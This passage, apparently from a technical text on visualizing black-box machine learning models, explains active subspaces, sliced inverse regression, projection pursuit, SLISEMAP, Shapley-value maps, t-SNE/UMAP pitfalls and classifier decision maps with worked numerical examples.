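For the worked example, f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, the gradient is (1 + x2, x1 + x2). Averaging the products over the feature distribution gives

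C = [[2, 1.9], [1.9, 3.8]]

with eigenvalues 5.00 and 0.80. The leading direction is (0.53, 0.85), and it carries 86 percent of the total mean squared slope. Plotted against u = 0.53·x1 + 0.85·x2, the predictions follow a lopsided U, 0.79·u² + 0.71·u − 0.03. The vertical scatter around this curve is what the projection lost, since it comes from cases that have the same u but different predictions. Its standard deviation is 0.41 at two standard deviations below the mean of u and 0.15 at two above, so the curve describes the model less precisely on the left.

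| Horizontal axis | Weights (x1, x2) | Share of the prediction's variance left as scatter |
|---|---|---|
| x1 alone | (1, 0) | 13.8% |
| x2 alone | (0, 1) | 7.4% |
| First principal component | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.9% |
| Leading eigenvector of C | (0.53, 0.85) | 1.6% |

The plot leaves out 14 percent of the mean squared slope, but the scatter is only 1.6 percent of the variance because the data do not extend far in the omitted direction. The eigenvalues measure how steep the model is, and the scatter depends on both this steepness and the extent of the data. Constantine and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the best curve is at most a constant times the sum of the omitted eigenvalues, where the constant depends on the feature distribution. In the worked example the constant is 0.105, so the limit is 0.084, and the actual error is 0.081. If x1 and x2 were uncorrelated, the scatter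 would be 35 percent of the same function's variance.

The first principal component does almost as well here because the data lie along the diagonal and f happens to change a lot in that direction. But if the dummy features x3 and x4 had a correlation of 0.95, the first principal component would be their sum, and the predictions plotted against it would form a shapeless cloud. The leading eigenvector of C would stay the same, because the slopes of f in x3 and x4 are zero everywhere.

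### How many directions to keep

Constantine, Zaharatos and Campanelli (2014), in *Discovering an Active Subspace in a Single-Diode Solar Cell Model*, choose the dimension of an active subspace by looking for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, because a sample of gradients determines the subspace more accurately when the gap is large. To check the gap, they resample the gradients many times and recompute the eigenvalues. In PCA, analysts often keep enough components to reach a chosen share of the variance, but they consider such rules poorly justified for active subspaces.

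Some functions have no gap between eigenvalues. For x1·x2 with independent standard normal features, both eigenvalues are 1, so every direction is equally important. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) also recommends using the largest gap to choose the subspace's dimension, and notes that not every function has an active subspace.

A model that predicts a solar cell's maximum power has one clearly dominant direction. Constantine, Zaharatos and Campanelli estimated the model's gradients at 1,000 random settings of its five inputs. The first eigenvalue was nearly ten times the second, and a plot of 100 predictions against the leading direction showed a tight, steadily rising trend. The weights were 0.77 for the short-circuit current, 0.47 for the ideality factor (a measure of how the diode departs from an ideal one), −0.42 for the logarithm of the saturation current,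 and close to zero for two resistances. The weighted sum reduced the five inputs to one variable, whereas selecting important inputs individually would have left three. Engineers still use the method, for example in *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026).

The matrix C depends only on the model's prediction function. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that neural networks with differently arranged hidden units have the same matrix if they compute the same function. This limits the matrix's use in research on how networks learn, but not in plots of a black-box model.

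### Models that supply no gradients

Neural network software can usually compute gradients exactly, but an analyst who can only request predictions has to estimate them. The simplest way is to raise each feature in turn by a tiny amount and divide the change in the prediction by the size of the step. Each case needs one prediction as it stands and one per feature, so 1,000 cases with ten features need 11,000 predictions. The altered cases stay close to real ones, so the method extrapolates far less than PD does.

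Tiny steps work badly if the predictions are noisy. An analyst can instead fit a plane to the predictions for nearby cases and use its slopes, although the estimates can be very poor if the cases are too sparse. The analyst can also fit a smooth substitute to the model's predictions. *Sequential Learning of Active Subspaces* (Wycoff, Binois and Wild, 2019) shows that if the substitute is a Gaussian process (a common method for smooth interpolation), a formula gives the estimate of C without any differencing.

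Tree models need a different approach, because tiny steps on their surfaces give slopes of zero or, at a jump, enormous ones. Wycoff (2024), in *Regression Trees Know Calculus*, estimates slopes from the tree's own splits:

slope ≈ 2 · (mean on the right − mean on the left) / width of the region

The factor of 2 is there because the centres of the two halves are half a width apart. For example, if a split halves a region that runs from 0 to 2 in x1, and the mean target is 1 on the left and 3 on the right, the estimated slope is 2. Lower splits on the same feature replace this estimate with more local ones, and a feature that the tree never splits on gets a slope of zero. Wycoff proves that, for smooth functions and under standard conditions, the estimates approach the true gradient as the data and the number of splits grow. The estimates therefore show the smooth trend behind the steps, which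 is usually what a reader wants to see, but they don't show how jagged the fitted surface is.

### Sufficient dimension reduction

Sufficient dimension reduction is a family of statistical methods that find important directions without gradients. They look for the smallest set of weighted sums of the features that contains everything the features reveal about the target. For a black-box model, the prediction takes the place of the target. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery* (Glaws, Constantine and Cook, 2017) proves that a few weighted sums are sufficient for a noiseless function exactly when it is a ridge function of those sums.

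The best-known method, sliced inverse regression (SIR), reverses the usual approach by examining the features at a given prediction. It first transforms the features to be uncorrelated with unit variance. It then sorts the cases by prediction, divides them into groups of equal size and averages the features within each group. These groups are the "slices" in the method's name, not slices of the response surface. The leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the group averages are the estimated directions. If the predictions rise steadily along one direction, the group averages line up along it.

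SIR fails for symmetric effects. Glaws and colleagues use x1·x2 with independent standard normal features as an example. The function has the same value at (x1, x2) and (−x1, −x2), so the features average to zero in every group and SIR finds no direction, even though the function depends on both features. The worked example is close to this case. Without its first term, x1, f would be x2²/2 + x1·x2, which is also symmetric. SIR would again find nothing, whereas the averaged gradient products would have eigenvalues of 4.76 and 0.04 and reveal a clear leading direction. With x1 included, SIR can use only the difference between the two arms of the U.

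Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) compares the covariance of the features in each group with their overall covariance, which reveals symmetric effects. If the model predicts x1·x2, for example, the two features have the same sign in the groups with high predictions and opposite signs in the groups with low ones. *Unified Distributed Estimation Framework for Sufficient Dimension Reduction Based on Conditional Moments* (2025) describes directional regression as another method that adds this information about variances. Estimating covariances takes more cases per group than estimating averages, so SAVE performs worse than SIR on small samples. An analyst who can request unlimited predictions can create larger samples if the new feature vectors are realistic.

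If the features have an elliptically symmetric distribution, such as a normal distribution, every direction that SIR and SAVE find is guaranteed to matter to the prediction. Glaws and colleagues warn that features spread evenly over a box can produce spurious directions. *Adjusting inverse regression for predictors with clustered distribution* (2023) adapts SIR to data that form clusters. The adjusted method needs only a weaker version of the symmetry condition within each cluster, and it can also detect symmetric effects. Even when the condition holds, SIR and SAVE may miss some important directions, so the scatter in the final plot is a necessary check for missing directions.

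### Projection pursuit

Projection pursuit searches for projections that score highly on some index of interest, such as departure from a normal distribution. Projection pursuit regression, which Friedman and Stuetzle introduced around 1980, applies the idea to prediction. It fits a sum of ridge functions,

g1(u1) + g2(u2) + … + gr(ur)

in which each u is a different weighted sum of the features and each g is a smooth curve that the method estimates from the data. An analyst can fit this sum to a black-box model's predictions and draw one curve for each term.

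Two curves reproduce the worked example exactly:

f = (x1 + x2)²/2 + (x1 − x1²/2)

One curve is a parabola in x1 + x2, and the other is a function of x1. Separate curves for x1 and x2 could not add up to f, because f contains an interaction. The two curves are not unique, though. With s = x1 + 1.5·x2 and t = x1 − 0.5·x2, the sum (s² + s)/4 + (3t − t²)/4 also equals f everywhere. The curves therefore describe the model only when added together. A reader who took x1 − x1²/2 as the effect of x1 would wrongly conclude that predictions always fall once x1 exceeds 1.

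*Scalable black-box model explainability through low-dimensional visualizations* (Sinha, 2017), an MIT master's thesis, uses projection pursuit to explain predictions for single data points. A separate method, based on generalized additive models, gives an overview of all the features. Sinha designed both as interactive displays for data with many points and features.

The worked example shows why a single case may need its own direction. At (1, 1) the gradient of f is (2, 2), so both features matter equally. At (−1, −1) the gradient is (0, −2), so a small change in x1 has no effect. The global direction (0.53, 0.85) matches neither gradient.

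### Tours through many projections

If no single projection is adequate, a tour can show many of them as a smooth animation. Wickham and colleagues viewed sampled predictions with a grand tour, which moves through randomly chosen projections. A guided tour moves towards projections that score highly on a projection pursuit index. In a manual tour, the user changes the weight of a chosen feature in the projection.

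A grand tour eventually comes close to every view, but this takes a long time in many dimensions. In a ten-dimensional space, a random plane captures on average only a fifth of the squared length of any given direction. Most frames would therefore show the active direction of a ten-feature model heavily mixed with directions that hardly affect the prediction. A guided tour can search more efficiently. If the analyst labels the cases by predicted class and chooses an index that increases with the separation between classes, the tour moves towards the directions that affect the classifier's predictions.

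*dtour* (2026) combines the three kinds of tour in a browser-based tool. A large scatterplot sits inside a ring of small previews, which show selected projections called keyframes. Moving a circular slider animates the plot from one keyframe to the next, and users can drag the features' axes in manual mode. The tool's "guided tour" follows any prepared sequence of keyframes, whether or not they came from a search for interesting projections. On a laptop, the animation ran at 60 frames per second or more with up to five million points, and at 25 frames per second with 20 million.

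One of its demonstrations compares a UMAP plot of 276,000 cells from developing mouse brains with a tour of the first eight principal components. Cells of the choroid plexus, a tissue that produces brain fluid, formed two distant clusters in the UMAP plot but stayed together throughout the tour, so the gap was probably an artefact of UMAP. The same comparison would be useful for a UMAP plot coloured by a model's predictions.

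Like any scatterplot, *dtour* leaves the space between the cases blank. Distant frames of an animation are also hard to compare, which is one reason for the ring of previews.

### Rendering a model over a chosen plane

In 2025, Bi, Gao and Fang's *A Subspace Projection Based Technique for Visualizing Machine Learning Models* proposed filling in the blank space by treating the model as a continuous function and giving every pixel of a plane a value. The user chooses two features or two weighted sums as axes, such as the first two principal components. Each pixel then corresponds to all the feature vectors with those two coordinates. With 104 features, 102 dimensions remain free, so the software must select which of the many possible predictions to show.

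One option is to choose a single feature vector for each pixel. The software projects the training cases onto the plane and interpolates the remaining features between them, giving nearby cases more weight. The plot then shows the model's predictions on a curved sheet through the training cases. The other option is to sample many feature vectors for each pixel and show the average, a percentile or a histogram of their predictions.

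These options can give very different pictures. Suppose the axes for the worked example are x1 and the dummy x3, which leaves x2 free. At x1 = 2, interpolation from nearby cases sets x2 to about 1.8, and the prediction is 7.2. If the software instead samples x2 evenly between −3 and 3, the average prediction is 3.5 and the median is 2. The interpolated sheet stays near the data, as a marginal plot does, while the sampled average includes unrealistic combinations of feature values, as a PD plot does.

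Bi and colleagues applied the method to three models that grade Alzheimer's disease from brain connectivity, age, body mass index (BMI) and other features. On the interpolated surfaces, the predicted risk seemed higher for people in their late fifties with a low BMI and for people in their eighties with a high one. On the median and average surfaces, the predicted risk rose with both age and BMI. Bi and colleagues say that these surfaces mostly confirm the interpolated ones, but the two sets differ for younger people with a low BMI. Neither pattern is good evidence about the disease, because the study had 158 participants and 104 features, and the models were only 70 to 73 percent accurate.

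They also applied the method to a loan data set with 10,000 cases. All three models predicted a higher default risk at both very low and very high incomes, but the boosted trees had rougher surfaces than the support vector machine and the neural network. This difference would be hard to see from separate data points.

### Mixed axes, units and local effects

A weighted sum of many features is hard to interpret. A reader knows what an increase in a house's floor area means, but not an increase in 0.53 times its standardised area plus 0.85 times its standardised number of bedrooms. One remedy is to round the weights and check how much the scatter grows. In the worked example, replacing the active direction with the plain sum x1 + x2 makes the axis easy to describe and raises the scatter only slightly, from 1.6 to 1.9 percent of the variance. Rounding helps little when there are dozens of similar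 weights.

The directions also depend on the units, as in PCA. If x1 is recorded in a unit ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger and its slopes ten times smaller. The leading direction, converted back to the old units, changes from (0.53, 0.85) to (0.45, 0.89), and its share of the mean squared slope rises from 86 to 99.7 percent. The plot is about as good as before, with 1.8 percent of the variance left as scatter, which is another reason not to judge a projection by its eigenvalue share. Standardising the features removes the dependence on units but not on range. In the solar cell study, the two resistances had small weights partly because their permitted ranges were narrow. Constantine and colleagues point out that almost any smooth function seems to have a single active direction over small enough ranges, because it is nearly linear there.

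The most serious objection is that an average over the whole feature distribution can miss an effect confined to a few cases. Suppose a feature has a slope of 5 for 1 percent of cases and no effect on the rest. It adds only 0.25 to the corresponding entry of C, whereas the leading eigenvalue in the worked example is 5.00. A random sample of 100 gradients has a 37 percent chance of containing none of these cases.

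Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, tested the averaged matrix on classifiers of 8 × 8-pixel images in which a four-pixel shape determined the class. The diagonal of C gives the mean squared slope for each pixel, which makes a single map of important pixels for all images. Katakam scored overlap with the true shape from 0 to 1. When the shape stayed in one place and multiplied the brightness of the background, the map scored 0.337, compared with 0.048 for integrated gradients, a method that explains each image separately. When the shape appeared at random positions and angles, the map scored 0.080, barely better than random guessing (0.061), while integrated gradients scored 0.540.

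Abrupt thresholds cause a different kind of failure. In the three-feature example of Goldstein and colleagues, x3 determines the sign of the effect of x2. The squared slopes don't cancel, so the leading direction is x2, and the plot shows the cross that the PD curve hides. But the slope in x3 is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. The averaged matrix therefore gives x3 an eigenvalue of zero, lower than that of x1, which has almost no effect. The scatter in the plot shows that something is missing, but the eigenvectors don't show that it is x3.

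## Arranging data points by how the model treats them

A projection onto shared directions averages a model's slopes over all cases, so it can miss effects that occur in only a few of them. An analyst can instead describe the model's behaviour at each case and draw a map that places cases with similar descriptions close together. A large, old house and a small, new one can then appear close together on the map, as long as the model prices them by the same rule.

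### Two descriptions of a single prediction

A local surrogate is a simple model, usually linear, that approximates the black-box model near one case. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), published in 2016, is the best-known way to get one. It samples artificial cases x′ around the real one and requests their predictions f(x′). As Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *ExplainReduce*, write it, LIME then chooses the linear model g that minimises

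Σ w(x′)·(f(x′) − g(x′))² + penalty

where w is larger for artificial cases closer to the real one, and the penalty keeps g simple. The coefficients of g are estimates of the model's slopes around the case.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the difference between a case's prediction and the mean prediction among the features. The calculation starts from the mean prediction and fills in the case's feature values one at a time. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected prediction when its value is filled in, taken over all possible orders. Features not yet filled in usually take values from other cases in the data, as in partial dependence.

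In the worked example, f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, the two features can be filled in in only two orders. For the case (−1, −1), filling in x1 first moves the expected prediction from 1.4 to −0.5, a change of −1.9. Filling it in second changes nothing, because the expected prediction is already 0.5 once x2 is known. The Shapley value of x1 is the average of these two changes, −0.95.

| Case (x1, x2) | Prediction | Slopes in x1 and x2 | Shapley values of x1 and x2 |
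|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 0.5 | 0 and −2 | −0.95 and 0.05 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 and 0 | −0.45 and −0.95 |
| (1, 1) | 2.5 | 2 and 2 | 1.05 and 0.05 |
| (2, −2) | 0 | −1 and 0 | −0.45 and −0.95 |

At (−1, −1), the Shapley values attribute almost everything to x1, although a small change in x1 has no effect there. The slopes measure the effect of small changes from the case itself, whereas the Shapley values compare the case with the average.

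Maps based on the two descriptions can therefore arrange the same points differently. The points (0, 0) and (2, −2) have identical Shapley values, so a map of Shapley values puts them on the same spot, even though the slope in x1 is 1 at one point and −1 at the other. In a linear model, all cases have the same slopes and form a single group on a map of slopes, while a map of Shapley values spreads them out according to how far each feature is from its mean.

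### Fitting the map and the local models together

Björklund, Mäkelä and Puolamäki (2022), in *SLISEMAP*, give each case both a position on a plane and its own local model, and fit them together so that each local model also predicts well for the case's neighbours on the map. For regression, SLISEMAP minimises

Σᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ·(gᵢ(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + λ·Σᵢ Σₖ |bᵢₖ|

with the weights

Wᵢⱼ = exp(−Dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(−Dᵢₖ)

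Here yⱼ is the black-box prediction for case j, and gᵢ is the local model of case i. The squared term is the error that case i's model makes on case j. The weight Wᵢⱼ depends on Dᵢⱼ, the distance between the two cases on the map, and makes errors on close neighbours count most. The weights for each i add up to 1. The last term penalises large coefficients bᵢₖ and pushes unimportant ones to zero, which makes the local models easier to read and less likely to overfit.

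Suppose a map of the worked example contains only (1, 1), (0.8, 1.2) and (−1, −1). The local model 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 1.5 has the same value and slopes as f at (1, 1). At (0.8, 1.2) it predicts 2.5, close to the true f of 2.48. At (−1, −1) it predicts −5.5, but f is 0.5, so the squared error is 36. If (0.8, 1.2) is at distance 1 from (1, 1) on the map and (−1, −1) is at distance 5, their weights are 0.27 and 0.005, and the weighted error is 0.18. Swapping their positions raises the weighted error to 9.6. Minimising the loss therefore moves (−1, −1) away from (1, 1).

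Without a limit on the map's size, the optimiser could push all the points infinitely far apart, and each local model would only have to fit its own case. SLISEMAP prevents this by fixing the radius of the map, which is the root mean square distance of the points from the centre. With a radius near zero, all weights are equal and every case gets the same global linear model. A larger radius makes the local models more local and more likely to overfit. In the three-case example, doubling the radius lowers the weight of the closer neighbour from 0.27 to 0.12. Björklund and colleagues found that radii between 3 and 4 worked best in tests on several data sets, and they set the default to 3.5.

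The algorithm starts from the PCA positions and fits the local models to them. It then moves each case to the neighbourhood whose models suit it best, adjusts all positions and coefficients together by gradient descent, and repeats both steps until the loss stops falling. For classifiers, the local models are logistic regressions, and a distance between class probabilities replaces the squared error. With two classes, the analyst can also convert the probabilities to log-odds and use linear regression.

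### Maps of a toy function, house prices and digits

Björklund and colleagues illustrate SLISEMAP with 99 cases that have four independent, normally distributed features. The model returns the largest of the first three. A PCA plot of the cases shows a shapeless cloud, while SLISEMAP produces three clusters, one for each feature that can be the largest. Within a cluster, the local model returns that feature. The irrelevant fourth feature has no influence on the map. All three clusters contain the same mix of high and low predictions because a case's position depends on the rule the model applies to it, not on the predicted value.

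On the Boston housing data, the share of land used for industry had a weak positive coefficient in most local models but a strongly negative coefficient in one cluster, where the cases had more industry than the rest. A map of a neural network that distinguishes handwritten 2s from 3s showed about four clusters. In one of them, the local models relied mainly on the lower curve of the 3.

### How well neighbours share a local model

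The tests of SLISEMAP measure coverage, the share of a case's neighbours on the map for which its local model has a small error. An error counts as small if it falls within a limit that a single global linear model would meet for 30 percent of the cases. The other methods in the tests fit local models to fixed positions from PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. In *Using Slisemap to interpret physical data*, Seppäläinen, Björklund and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on two sets of molecules and on simulated particle jets, the sprays of particles from proton collisions.

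| Data | SLISEMAP | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Spam e-mail | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Synthetic, three linear rules | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Atmospheric molecules | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Particle jets | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Small organic molecules | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

SLISEMAP's lead is unsurprising, since its loss function optimises almost exactly what coverage measures. The other methods' low scores are more informative because they show that, on most of these data sets, neighbours on a feature-based map share a local model hardly more often than the 30 percent that a global model achieves. A version of UMAP that also uses the target scored between 0.31 and 0.33 on the first three data sets, because cases with similar targets can follow different rules. Some targets were predictions of trained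 models and others were measurements or results of physical calculations, but SLISEMAP handles them all the same way.

Arranging the local models on a plane reduces the number of cases each one fits. SLISE, an earlier method from the same group, fits each case's model separately to as many real cases as possible. On the Boston data, SLISE's models fitted 46 percent of all cases, compared with 35 percent for SLISEMAP's. On the three other data sets in that test, SLISEMAP's local models fitted between 23 and 28 percent of all cases, fewer than the global model did, so they are useful within their own neighbourhoods but not as general rules.

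The position of a single case can also be ambiguous. In the toy example, a case whose first two features tie for the largest fits equally well into two clusters. To find out how often this happens in real data, Seppäläinen and colleagues drew pairs of samples that shared half of their cases, made a map of each, and compared the neighbours of the shared cases. The neighbourhoods were reasonably stable for the jets but less so for the molecules, whereas the set of local models was stable for all three data sets. The kinds of behaviour the map shows are therefore more reliable than a particular molecule's cluster. They also shuffled the target and refitted the map. The loss was always lower on the real data, so the maps showed more than noise.

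The distances between clusters mean little on these maps. The weights are close to zero for points more than a few units apart, so moving two distant clusters farther apart hardly changes the loss. In addition, a plane can represent independent distances between at most three clusters.

### SLIPMAP and smaller sets of local models

SLISEMAP compares every local model with every case, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of cases. On 1,000 air quality cases it took 160 seconds, compared with about 10 for fitting local models to a t-SNE map. Björklund and colleagues suggest fitting a random sample and adding the remaining cases one at a time without moving the others. For most of their data sets, a sample of a few hundred cases was enough.

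SLIPMAP, published in 2024, removes the bottleneck by fixing the number of local models in advance, usually far below the number of cases, and assigning each case to one of them. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of cases. The University of Helsinki, where both methods originated, reports that SLIPMAP also handles noisy data better and can make predictions for new cases.

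ExplainReduce selects a few local models from a large set produced by any method, repeatedly adding the one that most improves a chosen objective, such as low error or the number of cases explained. On many of twelve data sets, five local models selected from 500 matched the black-box model on new cases about as well as all 500 did. On census data about incomes, however, one global linear model came closer to the black-box model on new cases than the full set of local models did. One reason may be that each new case used the local model of the nearest training case, which isn't always the right one. ExplainReduce produces no map, so an analyst still has to find out where each selected model applies.

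### Maps of Shapley values

A simpler way to make a map is to compute the Shapley values of every case, treat them as a new table of data, and project it with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. All the columns are in the units of the prediction, so it no longer matters whether a feature was measured in metres or millimetres. Features that the model ignores have a value of zero everywhere, so they don't affect the map.

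In the worked example, this removes the dummy features x3 and x4, which took up the second axis of the PCA plot of the original features. The first two principal components of the Shapley values contain all the variation in the values of x1 and x2. With a fitted model, the dummies' Shapley values would be small instead of exactly zero.

Chan, Yuan and colleagues built SUBPLEX, a visual tool for exploring local explanations in groups, or subpopulations. It combines a projection of these explanations with clustering, so users can see which cases the model predicts for similar reasons and which are outliers. SUBPLEX runs inside a computational notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. Chan and colleagues designed it with data scientists for finding faults in models, selecting features and detecting bias. In their evaluation, seeing explanations by group encouraged users to form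 more ideas about a model. This is evidence that SUBPLEX helps users generate hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the groups are accurate.

### From the map to a projection for one case

The axes of a map of Shapley values do not correspond directly to the original features. The R package cheem, by Spyrison, Cook and Biecek, links the map to the features by showing a PCA plot of each side by side, together with a plot of observed against predicted values. Selecting points in one plot highlights the same cases in the others. A case that is unremarkable in the feature plot but isolated in the Shapley plot is a good candidate for closer study.

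The user then picks that case and another to compare it with. cheem scales the first case's Shapley values to unit length and uses them as the weights of a linear projection of all the cases onto one axis. In a manual tour, the user changes the weight of one feature at a time. If the two cases are still far apart when a feature's weight reaches zero, the difference between them on this axis doesn't depend on that feature.

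The starting projection is a hypothesis to test. For the case (−1, −1) in the worked example, the weights are −1.00 for x1 and 0.05 for x2, so the projection shows almost nothing but x1. But the slope of f at that point is 0 in x1 and −2 in x2. An analyst who mistook the projection axis for the direction in which the prediction changes would choose the wrong feature.

### What gaps and sizes on a nonlinear map do not mean

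t-SNE and UMAP favour neighbours over larger distances, and their settings control the balance. In t-SNE, a low perplexity, which means that few neighbours count for each case, can break a continuous cloud into small clumps. With a high value, broad structure has more influence, but a group smaller than the perplexity has to find some of its neighbours elsewhere and may merge with another group. The number of neighbours in UMAP has a similar effect.

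t-SNE also has an exaggeration setting, which strengthens the attraction between neighbours. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) reports that low exaggeration gives more separate clusters and keeps more of each point's nearest neighbours, while high exaggeration emphasises connections between clusters.

t-SNE can draw a tight group and a loose group at the same size, because the bell curves it places around the cases are narrow in dense regions and wide in sparse ones. Readers therefore can't use a cluster's size to judge how much its cases vary.

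Gaps in a t-SNE plot are just as unreliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) builds its proof on the fact that adding the same constant to all squared distances doesn't change the t-SNE result. The constant cancels out because each neighbour probability is one exponential divided by a sum of exponentials. If two groups have distances of 1 within each group and 10 between them, adding 10,000 to the squared distances changes these to 100.005 and 100.499. The silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and 0 for no separation, falls from 0.9 to 0.005, but the t-SNE plot stays the same. Independent noise in many features has nearly the same effect, because it adds about the same amount to every squared distance.

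Bergam and colleagues also show that adding a single case can destroy the clusters in a plot. They placed the case at the mean of two high-dimensional groups. In many dimensions, the original cases are all roughly equally far from one another, and each is about 30 percent closer to the mean than to any other original case. The added case therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of all the others.

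Running the algorithm several times catches some of these problems, because a pattern that disappears in a second run is unreliable, but a pattern that persists may still be an artefact. According to *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), the clusters and outliers change from run to run on some data sets, while on others the plots are extremely stable even though they fit noise.

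Researchers often misread these maps in published work. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers and interviewed 12 researchers who use such maps and eight who study them. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, cluster density or how well classes separate. People explaining a classifier often use the maps to judge class separation. Of the papers reviewed, 44 percent gave no reason for choosing their method. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* likewise found that researchers often interpret distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve them.

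Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE cannot show any case as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments distant outliers often ended up inside clusters. Analysts are often looking for a single case that the model handles unusually, and a PCA plot of the Shapley values is more likely to show such a case at its true distance.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

Two common measures check whether a map preserves neighbourhoods. Trustworthiness looks for false neighbours, which are close on the map but not in the original data:

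T = 1 − 2/(n·k·(2n − 3k − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (rᵢⱼ − k)

For each of the n cases, the inner sum covers the false neighbours among its k nearest on the map, and rᵢⱼ is the rank of case j by distance from case i in the original data. Continuity swaps the two spaces, so its inner sum covers the cases that are among the k nearest in the original data but not on the map. Both measures equal 1 when every case has the same k nearest neighbours in both spaces. For a map of Shapley values, the original data are the Shapley values, not the features.

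A map can have a high trustworthiness score and still contain considerable errors. With 1,000 cases and k = 10, the trustworthiness is still 0.95 if one of each case's ten neighbours on the map is false and has an original rank of 500, about what a randomly chosen case would have.

Neither measure detects the misleading gaps described above. Adding a constant to the squared distances leaves their order unchanged, so both data sets have the same trustworthiness and continuity. A Shepard diagram, which plots the original distance between each pair of cases against their distance on the map, does reveal the problem. In the example with two groups, all the original distances would lie between 100.005 and 100.499, although the map shows a wide gap.

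### Errors that come from the local explanations

If the local explanations are wrong, the map made from them will be wrong too, even if the projection is perfect. On the Boston data, Björklund and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 0.26 for LIME's local models at the cases they were meant to explain, compared with 0.11 for a single linear model of the whole data set. LIME does not require a local model to be accurate at the case it explains, and its artificial cases can be impossible, such as molecules that violate physical laws. SLISEMAP fits its local models only to real cases.

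Shapley values also depend on how the calculation fills in the missing features. Drawing their values from the whole data set, as above, leads to the same extrapolation as partial dependence. Drawing them only from cases that have similar values for the known features avoids this, but it can attribute part of a prediction to a feature that the model never uses, as a marginal plot does. At (−1, −1) in the worked example, switching to the second method changes the Shapley values from −0.95 and 0.05 to −0.50 and −0.40. The case appears to depend on x1 alone on the first method's map, and on both features about equally on the second's.

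To look for poor local surrogates, an analyst can colour each point on the map by its local model's error. Shapley values have no equivalent check, because both versions add up to exactly −0.9, the difference between the prediction and the mean.

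## Drawing a decision map of a classifier

On a coloured scatterplot, the blank area between a red and a blue cluster may contain a clean boundary, a patchwork of both colours or a third class. Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues (2019), in *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps*, point out that viewers have to guess where the boundaries lie. A decision map fills the blank area by colouring every pixel. Areas of one colour are decision zones, and the lines between them are decision boundaries.

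The predictions on a decision map are real outputs of the model, but most of the feature vectors behind them are artificial. If these vectors are poor, the map can misrepresent the classifier even though every colour matches the model's prediction for its vector. Much of the research on decision maps is therefore about how well they agree with the model.

### From the data to a coloured image

The methods in this section share one procedure:

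1. Train the classifier f.
2. Project the cases onto a plane with a method P, such as t-SNE or UMAP.
3. Train an inverse projection P⁻¹. This is often a neural network that takes the two map coordinates of a case and learns to return its full feature vector.
4. Lay a grid of pixels over the projected cases, for example 300 by 300.
5. Apply P⁻¹ to each pixel to get an artificial case.
6. Request the model's prediction for each artificial case.
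7. Colour each pixel by the predicted class.
8. Shade the pixels by the model's confidence or by the distance to the nearest decision boundary. This step is optional.

The colour of a pixel p represents f(P⁻¹(p)). Rodrigues and colleagues use several cases per pixel. They take the real cases that land on the pixel, add artificial ones if there are too few, and reduce the colour's saturation when the predictions disagree.

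The worked example, f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, becomes a classifier if it predicts "positive" when f is above zero and "negative" otherwise. With the dummy features x3 and x4 included, a PCA plot has x1 + x2 on its horizontal axis and a mixture of the dummies on its vertical axis. The simplest inverse of PCA sets the two dropped directions to their mean of zero, so every pixel gets a feature vector with x1 = x2. If both equal v, then f = v + 1.5·v², which is negative only when v is between −2/3 and 0. The decision map therefore has a vertical negative band between two positive ones.

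### Shading by confidence and by distance

*SDBM* (Oliveira, Espadoto and colleagues, 2022) draws a pixel darker when the model gives its predicted class a lower probability. In its maps of four classifiers of news reports, one corner contained no training cases. Three classifiers had low confidence there, but the fourth, a support vector machine, had high confidence. Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the support vector machine is probably wrong there, but the map shows only that it is overconfident, because nobody knows the right labels for artificial cases.

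Confidence is less informative for neural networks, which are often almost certain everywhere except right at a boundary. Distance to the boundary can distinguish places with equal confidence, but it must be measured in the original feature space, because the projection stretches some areas of the map and compresses others. Rodrigues and colleagues estimate this distance by finding the nearest real case that the model assigns to a different class, then repeatedly halving the line between that case and the pixel's feature vector until they locate the change of class. This can only overestimate the distance, since the boundary may be closer in a direction that contains no data.

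Differentiable decision maps, which Machado, Behrisch and Telea introduced in 2024, use adversarial examples to estimate how far each pixel's feature vector is from a decision boundary. An algorithm looks for the smallest change to the vector that makes the model predict another class, and the size of this change is the estimated distance. The algorithm needs the model's gradients, so it doesn't work for every black-box model. *Enhanced Decision Maps for Exploring Classification Models* (Wang, 2025) describes a test of such a map on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The map showed one small zone as very close to a boundary. Adding ten mislabelled artificial cases from this zone to the training data and retraining the network changed the class of the whole zone and moved the boundary between two other classes nearby.

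A third kind of shading shows the distance from each pixel's feature vector to the nearest training case. On the digit map, part of one boundary was far from any training case, yet the network's confidence was high except right beside the boundary. Confidence shading alone would not have shown that the network was extrapolating there.

### DBM, SDBM and DeepView

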